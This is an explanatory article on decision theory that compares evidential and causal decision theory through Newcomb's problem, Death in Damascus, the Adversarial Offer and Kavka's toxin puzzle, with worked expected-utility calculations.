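# Resolution in decision theory: choices that affect how their own outcomes are settled

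## What has to be settled before a choice has a value

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose without knowing for certain what each option will lead to. The standard theories give each option a number, called its value, and recommend an option with the highest value. To calculate these values, they assume that certain facts, such as tomorrow's weather, do not depend on what the agent chooses. This assumption is harmless for most decisions, but it fails when another party has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, when a bet stands only if the agent takes a particular option, or when the agent can prove things about its own behaviour before it acts. In these cases, the way the agent chooses helps settle the facts that the values of its options depend on.

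### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual description of a decision has three parts. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that matter to the result and lie outside the agent's control. An outcome is what follows from one act in one state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the case of someone wondering whether to live on a boat for a year, where the state in question is whether the boat is seaworthy. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how desirable it is, and each state a probability. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

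EU(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A, S)

The sum runs over all states S. In Thoma's example, life on the boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is sound and 20 if it is not. The two states are equally likely, so the expected utility of life on the boat is 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so the would-be sailor should go.

This is essentially the formula of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as the best known of its kind. Because P(S) does not depend on the act, the formula uses the same probabilities for every option, which is safe only if the states do not depend on what the agent does. A student who forgets this can talk himself out of studying by reasoning that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this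 example. The student's mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying makes it more likely.

"Does not depend on" can mean two different things, however. It can mean that the act has no influence on the state. Or it can mean that the act is no evidence about the state, which in symbols is

P(S) = P(S | A)

where P(S | A), the probability of S conditional on A, is P(S and A) divided by P(A). These come apart easily. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, although the first toss does nothing to the second. A state can therefore lie wholly outside the agent's control while the agent's act remains a sign of it.

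### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, the agent knows all this, and the agent cares only about the money.

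| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

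V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favors taking one box by a wide margin. A much less accurate predictor would be enough, since Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds that EDT favors one box whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 0.5005.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the formula is

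U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the act. Here two hypotheses matter, a full opaque box and an empty one. If x is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 · x, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 · x + $1,000 · (1 − x), which simplifies to $1,000,000 · x + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every x. Other versions of CDT replace P(K) with the probability of a conditional such as "if the agent were to take one box, the box would be full", but they give the same verdict here, since taking one box does nothing to fill it.

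The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory to whether P(S) = P(S | A), meaning that the act A is no evidence about the state S. The two theories always agree when this equation holds and the act and state together fix the outcome. In Newcomb's problem the equation fails because the agent's choice is evidence about the state, even though the agent has no control over the state.

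CDT holds the contents of the box constant across the two acts, while EDT holds the predictor's accuracy constant. If the states are redescribed as "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", with fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Savage's formula gives EDT's figures of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist will object that correctness is a bad choice of state because the agent influences it: once the box is full, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong. Lewis restricted his formula to causal hypotheses partly because the answer otherwise depends on how the states are divided.

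EDT's constant also needs defending. Presumably the agent's beliefs and desires produce both the choice and the prediction. An agent who knew those beliefs and desires well enough would learn nothing more about the prediction from the choice. The two conditional probabilities would then be equal, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and its critics reply that real agents seldom know themselves so well. Neal avoids the issue by stipulating that, in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change the probability, given either act, that the prediction is correct.

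### Three things that resolve

Decision theory has no agreed technical sense of "resolution". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a resolution of Newcomb's problem is a solution to it. The word does have fixed uses in economics and the philosophy of action. For economists, the resolution of uncertainty is a matter of when information arrives, and Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care about that timing. In the philosophy of action, a resolution is a firm intention. Richard Holton defines it as an intention designed to withstand contrary inclinations that the agent foresees, as Ginet explains in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*.

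In problems like Newcomb's, "resolution" must have a broader sense, which is the settling of something that the value of a choice depends on. Three things can be settled in this sense, and they need separate names.

An outcome is resolved when the facts that determine its payoff are settled. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. From then on, each act has a definite payoff, although the agent doesn't know what it is. A fact can be settled before anyone learns it. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), for example, ask readers to imagine that a lifetime's consumption is predetermined but unknown, and to consider whether they would pay to find out what it is.

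The choice is resolved when deliberation ends and the agent acts. Neal insists that the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has finished with the boxes, and is free to abandon an earlier view. Without that interval, deliberation might still influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT would have less to disagree about. Philosophers dispute whether the agent can have probabilities for its own acts during the interval. EDT needs them because P(A) is the denominator of the conditional probability in its formula. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so no such probabilities exist. James Joyce answered that a deliberator may have them, though betting could not measure them, because a bet on one's own act can change the act.

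An estimate is resolved when someone compares the value predicted for an option with what actually follows. This normally requires somebody to take the option. An agent who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 has only weakly tested the estimate of $990,000, because no single play could pay that amount. A serious test needs a record of many players, including some who took one box and some who took two. Causal and evidential theorists also disagree about what counts as a test. A causal theorist can infer from the open box that taking both would have paid $1,001,000. An evidential theorist's estimate of $11,000 is for the winnings of people who take both boxes, so a one-boxer's $1,000,000 has no bearing on it.

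### What it means to ignore a condition of resolution

A condition of resolution is whatever determines whether, when or how one of these things is settled. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on the prediction, which depends on what the predictor detected in the agent, so both are conditions of resolution. A theory ignores a condition of resolution when its formula holds fixed something that varies with what the theory recommends.

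Varying with the recommendation is different from varying with the act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows this difference in a causal model. The model has no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes earlier, but it does have one from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, since a predictor might pick up traces of how a person thinks. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Switching to CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them, on average, $1,000,000 · Δ, so it leaves people richer only if Δ is below 0.001.

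That threshold is very low. If the predictor stays 99% accurate after the switch, Δ is 0.98 and the CDT population is worse off by $979,000 per person, the same gap as in the EDT calculation. If the predictor relies only on traits such as age and schooling, which the switch doesn't change, Δ is zero and the CDT population is better off by $1,000 per person. The result assumes that people hold correct models of their situation and that EDT's followers take one box. Under those assumptions, the long-running dispute reduces to a question about the value of Δ.

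Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make a related complaint in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They argue that CDT neglects logical constraints that aren't causal. When two identical deterministic programs each choose whether to cooperate, CDT varies one program's act while holding the other's fixed, although the two acts cannot differ. They grant that CDT gives good advice to someone who can alter one program after the copy is made, but they think it gives bad advice to someone writing the program beforehand.

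Causal decision theorists mostly accept the arithmetic but reject the charge. They think it is right to hold the prediction fixed, because the act does not cause it and a good decision aims at good results rather than signs of them. They apply this even to an infallible predictor, since an agent who walks away with $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. If one-boxers end up rich, they argue, that is because the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many causal theorists can concede that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to take one box. CDT can recommend acquiring that disposition and still count taking one box as a mistake.

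This reply is consistent, and it shows that the two sides are partly evaluating different things. CDT ranks acts for an agent already standing in front of the boxes, while Sjölander's measure ranks theories by what happens when people adopt them. Other proposals rank policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. CDT can be right about the act and still leave people who follow it worse off than another theory would. Whether that counts against CDT as an account of rationality remains in dispute.

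Simply letting everything vary with the act does not help either, as another case from Soares and Fallenstein shows. A trading program believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, will demand $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying proves that there is no scandal, so EDT pays, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one. Averaged over all cases, whether or not a demand arrives, a program that pays loses about $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. CDT refuses because it holds fixed whether there is a scandal.

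### Fixed points

When a belief affects the facts it is about, we have to ask which beliefs would still be correct once someone held them. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, the fixed point of f(p) = 1 − p is p = 0.5. In decision problems, the input is usually a belief and the output is the facts that would result if someone held it, so the beliefs that remain correct are the fixed points.

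Sjölander runs into this problem when he defines EDT. Its followers choose by looking at the average winnings of people who make each choice, but those averages depend on what people choose. He admits a "touch of circularity" and removes it by attending to the order of causes. The agent's model exists first and produces the act, and the facts may then turn out to match the model.

Newcomb's problem is an easy case for an agent that follows CDT. Whatever probability the agent initially gives to taking both boxes, CDT recommends taking both. The only stable belief the agent can have about its own choice is therefore certainty that it will two-box. Two-boxing is also ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing the agent has chosen it.

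## Death in Damascus: every option looks worse once chosen

In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows CDT can decide to take both boxes and stay content with that decision. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which such a person can't stay content with any option. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. Death's appointment book gives a time and a city, and the man will die if and only if he is in that city at that time. The entry was written weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of where he will be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo.

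Let death have a utility of −10 and survival 0, and suppose the prediction is right 60% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If q is his probability that the book lists Aleppo, CDT values Aleppo at −10q and Damascus at −10(1 − q). He can't influence what the book lists, but his decision is evidence about it. Once he has decided on Aleppo, q is 0.6, so Aleppo is worth −6 and Damascus −4. If he switches to Damascus, the figures swap, so whichever city he chooses, the other looks better by 2.

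EDT has no difficulty here because it values both cities at −6 and is indifferent between them. CDT is unstable because it values the city he rejects using beliefs he holds only because he rejected it.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, introduced the requirement that a decision be ratifiable. He tested an act by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal version as

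U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B

where U(B ‖ A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated from the beliefs the agent expects to have once A is irrevocably chosen. With a 60% accurate prediction, U(Aleppo ‖ Aleppo) is −6 and U(Damascus ‖ Aleppo) is −4, so Aleppo fails the test. Damascus fails it by the same margin.

Jeffrey wanted ratifiability to bring EDT into line with CDT. It does so in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later conceded that it doesn't do so in every case. Paul Weirich and Harper applied the idea within CDT, testing each option on the supposition that the agent carries it out, rather than merely decides on it. The two suppositions can differ in value. Driving all the way through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to drive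 through it is a bad idea because the water may be deep enough to stop the car halfway.

A coin whose fall Death cannot predict gives the man a ratifiable option. Once he has decided to follow the toss, q is 0.5, and both cities and the toss are worth −5. But Weirich also described a version in which Death knows when someone is randomising and finds him wherever he goes. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, considers such penalties for randomising an artificial restriction on what the man can do, though he warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it.

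### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms proposed a way to reach a stable answer without flipping a coin. He treats deliberation as a step-by-step change in the agent's inclinations, which are represented as probabilities of the available acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes this as a feedback loop. The agent's inclinations are evidence about the state of the world, beliefs about the state determine the values of the options, and those values give the agent a reason to revise the inclinations.

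Suppose that Death predicts perfectly and the man is currently 80% inclined to go to Aleppo. He should then think it 80% likely that the book lists Aleppo, which gives

U(Aleppo) = 0.8 × (−10) = −8

U(Damascus) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2

Skyrms values the man's present position, the "status quo", as the average of these figures weighted by his inclinations:

0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−2) = −6.8

Damascus is better than the status quo and Aleppo is worse, so the man becomes more inclined to go to Damascus. Skyrms says a revision rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an option only when that option is better than the status quo.

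How far the inclination moves depends on the rule. One rule, which Joyce gives as an example, multiplies each option's probability by the ratio of its value to the value of the status quo. The rule needs positive utilities, so we can add 20 to every figure, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Aleppo is then worth 12 and the status quo 13.2, so the man's inclination to go to Aleppo falls from 80% to 0.8 × 12/13.2, or about 73%. Another round brings it to about 66%. The shifts stop at an equilibrium of 50%, where both cities and the status quo are worth −5 on the original scale. Armendt notes that a process with larger steps may swing back and forth but still settles down if the revisions shrink over time.

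The equilibrium needn't be 50-50. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, imagines a game show whose host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the contestant to leave, with a $10 bonus for taking box A. If the contestant thinks the money is in box A with probability p, box A is worth 100p + 10 and box B is worth 100(1 − p). They tie at $55 when p is 0.45. If the host is an excellent predictor, the contestant arrives at that probability when she is about 55% inclined to take box A.

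### When may the man act?

Skyrms's model leaves open whether a rational agent has to reach the equilibrium before acting. Arntzenius thinks the agent does. He regards decision instability as a real problem for CDT and holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision, a principle he calls Piaf's maxim. A firm decision for either city violates it. In his "deliberational decision theory", an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, and the step-by-step process only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Someone who acts while 50% confident of each act performs a "mixed" act, a kind of internal coin toss, and has nothing to regret.

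According to Joyce, the man should always value his options by his current beliefs. But he should act on those values only if he has taken account of all the relevant evidence freely available to him, including evidence about his own inclinations, and only if he can be confident that he will do what they recommend. When he is 80% inclined to go to Aleppo, he fails the second condition, since he expects to do the worse thing. At 50-50 he meets it trivially because the options are tied, and he may then pick either city. He will wish he had picked the other one as soon as he decides, but Joyce doesn't think this regret makes the act irrational.

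Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. His "unadorned" CDT recommends at each moment whatever is best by the agent's beliefs at that moment. Deliberation may end because the agent reaches equilibrium, gets tired or runs out of time, and the rational act is whichever is best by the agent's beliefs when it ends. This avoids demanding unlimited thought from people for whom thinking takes time and effort. Huttegger similarly thinks Joyce's evidence requirement is too demanding for real deliberators but suitable for ideal ones. Armendt also thinks the three accounts lead to the same practical advice, which is that anyone who sees that deliberation is heading for a tie can skip the calculation and just pick an option.

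When the man is 80% inclined to go to Aleppo, unadorned CDT endorses going to Damascus, which is worth −2 to him because he thinks he probably won't go there. If he becomes sure that he is going to Damascus, its value drops to −10. Joyce designed his confidence condition to rule out acts that look best only while they are unlikely.

The three accounts matter most for Andy Egan's 2007 objection to CDT. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary wants to shoot her rival, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. In Joyce's numerical version, a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. The probability that someone like Mary has the lesion is 30% overall, 75% given that she shoots and 12.5% given that she refrains. CDT initially values shooting at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so Egan concludes that it endorses a shot that Mary should expect to miss. Armendt replies that Egan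 has applied advice for Mary's initial beliefs to a later moment, when her beliefs have changed. Once she is set on shooting, the shot is worth −5, so under CDT she should refrain, but once she is set on refraining, it is worth 7.5, so she should shoot. On Joyce's view, she may act only when she thinks the lesion is 50% likely, at which point both options are worth 0. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails for a different reason, provided that the options in a decision are intentions.

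Even an unpredictable coin would not help Mary. Letting it decide would give her no evidence about her brain, so the chance of a lesion would remain 30% and shooting would still be worth 4. Tossing the coin would be worth only 2, so she would prefer to shoot. Joyce takes this to show that the probabilities in equilibrium should represent the relative strength of the agent's motives, not the settings of an internal randomising device.

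### If Death foresees how indecision ends

Skyrms calculates his average as though Death could learn nothing from the man's indecision about where he will end up. Schwarz argues in *Decision problems without equilibria* that this is a mistake whenever the predictor is good enough. He regards indecision as a real state of mind that causes acts, as a decision does, but as far as the agent can tell, chance determines which act follows. How the choice is resolved is then another event that somebody could predict.

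Suppose Death can perfectly foresee how the man's indecision will be resolved. If he is evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus, Death will be waiting in whichever city he ends up in, so his indecision is worth −10, not −5. He still doesn't know which city is in the book, so deciding firmly on either one would give him a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth −5. Both cities therefore look better than remaining undecided, and the 50-50 state is no longer stable.

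No other state of mind is an equilibrium either. Whatever the man's inclinations are, he expects to die, so his state of mind is worth −10, while the city he is less inclined to visit is always worth at least −5. This result doesn't require perfect foresight. If Death foresees every act with 60% accuracy, including acts that come from indecision, the 50-50 state is worth −6 and each city is still worth −5.

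Plommer had already made a closely related objection to mixed decisions. An animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a coin toss determines whether both are cats or both are dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you will certainly lose $100, even though the average value of the two bets is zero. Averaging works only if whatever selects the bet is independent of what the bet is about. When Death can foresee the outcome of indecision, whatever sends the man to Aleppo is correlated with Death's being there. Plommer argues that Arntzenius systematically makes the error of averaging in such cases, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

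Schwarz makes the problem more vivid by supposing that Death correctly predicts 60% of firm decisions but 100% of acts that come from indecision. A firm decision then gives the man a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives him none. He should surely make a firm decision, yet whichever city he decides on, he will think the other would have given him a 60% chance of survival.

One response is to treat indecision as merely having certain beliefs about what one will do, rather than as a state that produces acts. A theory of rational choice could then stop once it has specified those beliefs. Schwarz replies that decision theory should connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, and ideally provide instructions for building an ideal agent, so it should cover behaviour even when no option is ratifiable. He also argues that the problem returns in another form. Suppose Death's sister is watching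 the man and will kill him at once if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. He now has every reason to avoid the recommended beliefs, but neither city is ratifiable.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments on Schwarz's post that an equilibrium does exist. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one for any list of options. If indecision is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, the only equilibrium gives indecision a probability of zero and each city a probability of one half. To Gallow, that distribution looks just like being undecided, so a theory that counts indecision as an option would both require and forbid it. He therefore thinks defenders of deliberational CDT should leave indecision off the list. He also thinks the theory's sensitivity to whether indecision is listed counts against it.

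Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option but said it can still be the solution to a decision problem. A theory that recommends indecision must account for anything bad that indecision brings. Gallow's distribution is an equilibrium only on the disputed assumption that its value is the average of the two cities' values. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there is some set of inclinations at which neither city's value exceeds that average, but not that having those inclinations is as good as going to one of the cities.

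### Dionysos in Damascus

When no option is ratifiable, it may seem reasonable to let the man choose an unratifiable one. Schwarz's next case tests whether he may also do so when a ratifiable option exists. The man can now go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has probably predicted what the man will do, even if the act results from indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting there to draw the man into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Anyone who goes to Homs faces savage torture, whatever Dionysos predicted.

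| | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

As before, deciding on either Aleppo or Damascus gives the man reason to prefer the other, and no state of indecision between them is stable. Homs is ratifiable, because once he has decided to go there he should expect the gas elsewhere, which makes Homs worth −20 to him and either other city −25. Being partly inclined to go to Homs helps little. If Dionysos predicts perfectly and the man is otherwise evenly divided, the three cities have equal expected value only when he is about 66% inclined to go to Homs, and that value is about −13.5. Both −20 and −13.5 are much worse than the −1 he can expect if he simply goes to Aleppo.

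Schwarz is unsure what to make of this. A causal theorist could defend going to Homs with the same argument as for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dionysos has already prepared the gas because he expected a rational choice, and the man can only choose the best option given that. Or the man could notice that any reason against Aleppo would be an equally good reason against Damascus, and that both are far better than Homs.

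Schwarz lists four possible responses to problems with no equilibrium. The man may face a rational dilemma, in which every option is forbidden. Decision theory may be silent, so that nothing is forbidden or permitted. It may be indeterminate which options are permitted. Or we could look for a backup rule that selects among the unstable options. Only a backup rule is sure to give the man any advice, and philosophers have developed this response furthest.

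Schwarz sketches one such rule, which evaluates groups of options as well as single options. A group's value is the average of its members' values. Given that the man will go to Aleppo or Damascus, that pair is much better than Homs, so the pair is ratifiable even though its members aren't. Under this rule, the man should choose from the best ratifiable group. If no state of indecision within the group is stable, he may choose any of its members. In Dionysos's case, this permits Aleppo and Damascus and forbids Homs.

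Gallow and David Barnett have proposed another backup rule, on which ratifiability comes in degrees. With two options, the degree for A is U(A ‖ A) − U(B ‖ A), the amount by which A beats B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. In Death in Damascus both cities score −2, so the man can pick either. In Dionysos's case, Gallow compares Homs with the other two cities. A man who goes to Homs will think he has done 5 better than he would have in Aleppo or Damascus, while a man who goes to Aleppo will think he has done 9 better than he would have in Homs. So he should avoid Homs. But if the gas has a utility of −30 instead of −25, Homs has an advantage of 10 and Gallow recommends going there. Gallow accepts that choosing Homs would be terrible news about the man's situation, but he thinks what matters is how much the choice improves that situation.

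According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer objects that graded ratifiability sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than every alternative. Rhys Borchert and Spencer add that solutions to unstable problems are hard to combine with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The Adversarial Offer

Death in Damascus has no good option, and an agent who follows EDT does no better there than one who follows CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs a similar problem in which the agent can decline to buy. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer has no way to randomise that the seller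 can't foresee.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller was wrong about him, so on average he makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

CDT nevertheless recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain money. According to CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth $0, so he buys. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

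Ratifiability doesn't help here, because none of the three options is ratifiable. A buyer who has settled on box 1 will think box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $1.25. A buyer who has settled on declining will think the same of both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, who knows he follows CDT, expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

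The seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, as long as she adjusts the prize. This makes it harder to defend CDT by denying that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. With 60% accuracy, she could put $2.25 in the boxes. Under CDT, at least one box would still have an expected value of $0.125 or more after subtracting the price, while the buyer would lose $0.10 on average. People are predictable enough for that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read would be perfectly predictable.

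An unpredictable coin would protect some buyers, but a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers tossing one, and the seller can discourage it. Suppose she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him randomise. Buying at random then causes him to lose the prize and is worth about −$1, so CDT recommends against it and the original argument applies again.

Other defenders might say that such cases are irrelevant, or that the $0.20 loss is acceptable because people often see a decision differently at different times, as a CDT agent does before and after the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent's view changes there because the agent loses all influence over the contents of the box. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before either decision.

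They also consider changes to CDT. In one version, the buyer follows the plan he would have adopted on Monday. He avoids paying the $0.20, but he still loses money in the original offer, where he makes only one decision. They regard imprecise probabilities as more promising. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including, for each box, one in which that box is probably empty, and value each option using the distribution that is worst for it. He would then decline both boxes in this case but still take both in Newcomb's problem.

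Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in similar cases using Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, in which an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One weighting that her theory allows squares the probability of the better result. Buying a box that is 50% likely to contain $3 is then worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But when he is confident that he will decline, he should think each box at least 75% likely to be full, and buying one is then worth at least $0.69 under the same weighting. This degree of risk aversion therefore changes CDT's initial advice, but it doesn't make the refusal stable.

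Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that Oesterheld and Conitzer have judged CDT by the beliefs the buyer has before he deliberates. Neither choosing a particular box outright nor walking away is worthwhile by the beliefs he has when he chooses. He should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the box he ends up with is 50% likely to contain $3, and he makes an average profit of $0.50, while a follower of EDT walks away with nothing. If she can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box would then be right. He could understand someone saying that the norms of rationality don't settle what the buyer should do, in which case paying $0.20 on Monday is sensible for a person who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday.

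He finds a later example of Gallow's harder to dismiss. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If he decides to swap, he should expect A to hold the debt and B to hold nothing, so swapping costs him $60 and keeping A would cost him $100. If he decides to keep A, he should expect $100 in B, so swapping would be better even after the $60 fee. Swapping is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and by symmetry the same is true if he took B or C. With an infallible predictor, an agent who makes the ratifiable choice always loses $60, while a follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

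This loss doesn't depend on using out-of-date beliefs, and the decision to swap is stable. Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people who harm one another by each acting sensibly. Schwarz rejects the comparison because the agent wants the same thing at both stages, the largest total payoff. He thinks the example is more like Newcomb's problem, because the predictor leaves a debt in the first box for agents who will swap and leaves it empty for the others. On his view, followers of CDT lose the $60 because the setup puts them at a disadvantage.

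## The toxin puzzle: a reward settled before the act

In Death in Damascus and its relatives, the payoff depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer whose payoff depends only on what the agent intends at a certain moment. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will check whether she intends to. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once the money is in her account.

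This is harder than it sounds, because by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. She will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She expects to be rational tomorrow, so she expects not to drink. But she can't intend to do something she is convinced she won't do, so at midnight she lacks the intention and gets nothing.

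She can't get round this by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink. The contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the facts, or give herself an outside incentive, such as a legal agreement to hand all her assets to her least favourite political party if she fails to drink.

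The reward is settled at midnight and depends on whether she has already decided to drink. EDT helps in Newcomb's problem but not here, because by the afternoon she can check her bank balance, so drinking would give her no further evidence about whether she has won. Kavka also rules out any encouraging track record by stipulating that either she is the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

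### What stops her from intending

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to. Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The woman has a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, because reasons for action constrain our intentions as evidence constrains our beliefs. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor draws a lesson about rationality rather than ability, namely that it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational.

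In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) doubts that the lack of a reason to drink is the whole explanation. He imagines that an evil genius will force a man called Ted to drink any non-fatal toxin nearby unless Ted is going to drink it on purpose. Ted has no reason to drink the billionaire's toxin, but he is sure he will drink it anyway. Intending to drink it will make him no worse off, and tomorrow he will have no reason to abandon the intention. So he settles on drinking it, in a milk shake to hide the taste, and apparently wins the million.

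The case is contentious because if Ted drinks intentionally, then either people can act intentionally without a reason or Ted has some reason after all. Still, it separates having no reason to drink from believing that one won't, which go together for the rest of us. We know we will have no reason to drink, so we find it hard not to believe that we won't, and that belief makes it hard to intend to. Anyone who could change the belief might be able to form the intention.

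A fallible scanner doesn't make the puzzle go away. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, has the agent tell the scanner what she intends, and supposes that it recognises 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. If the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, then intending to drink and saying so is worth

0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000

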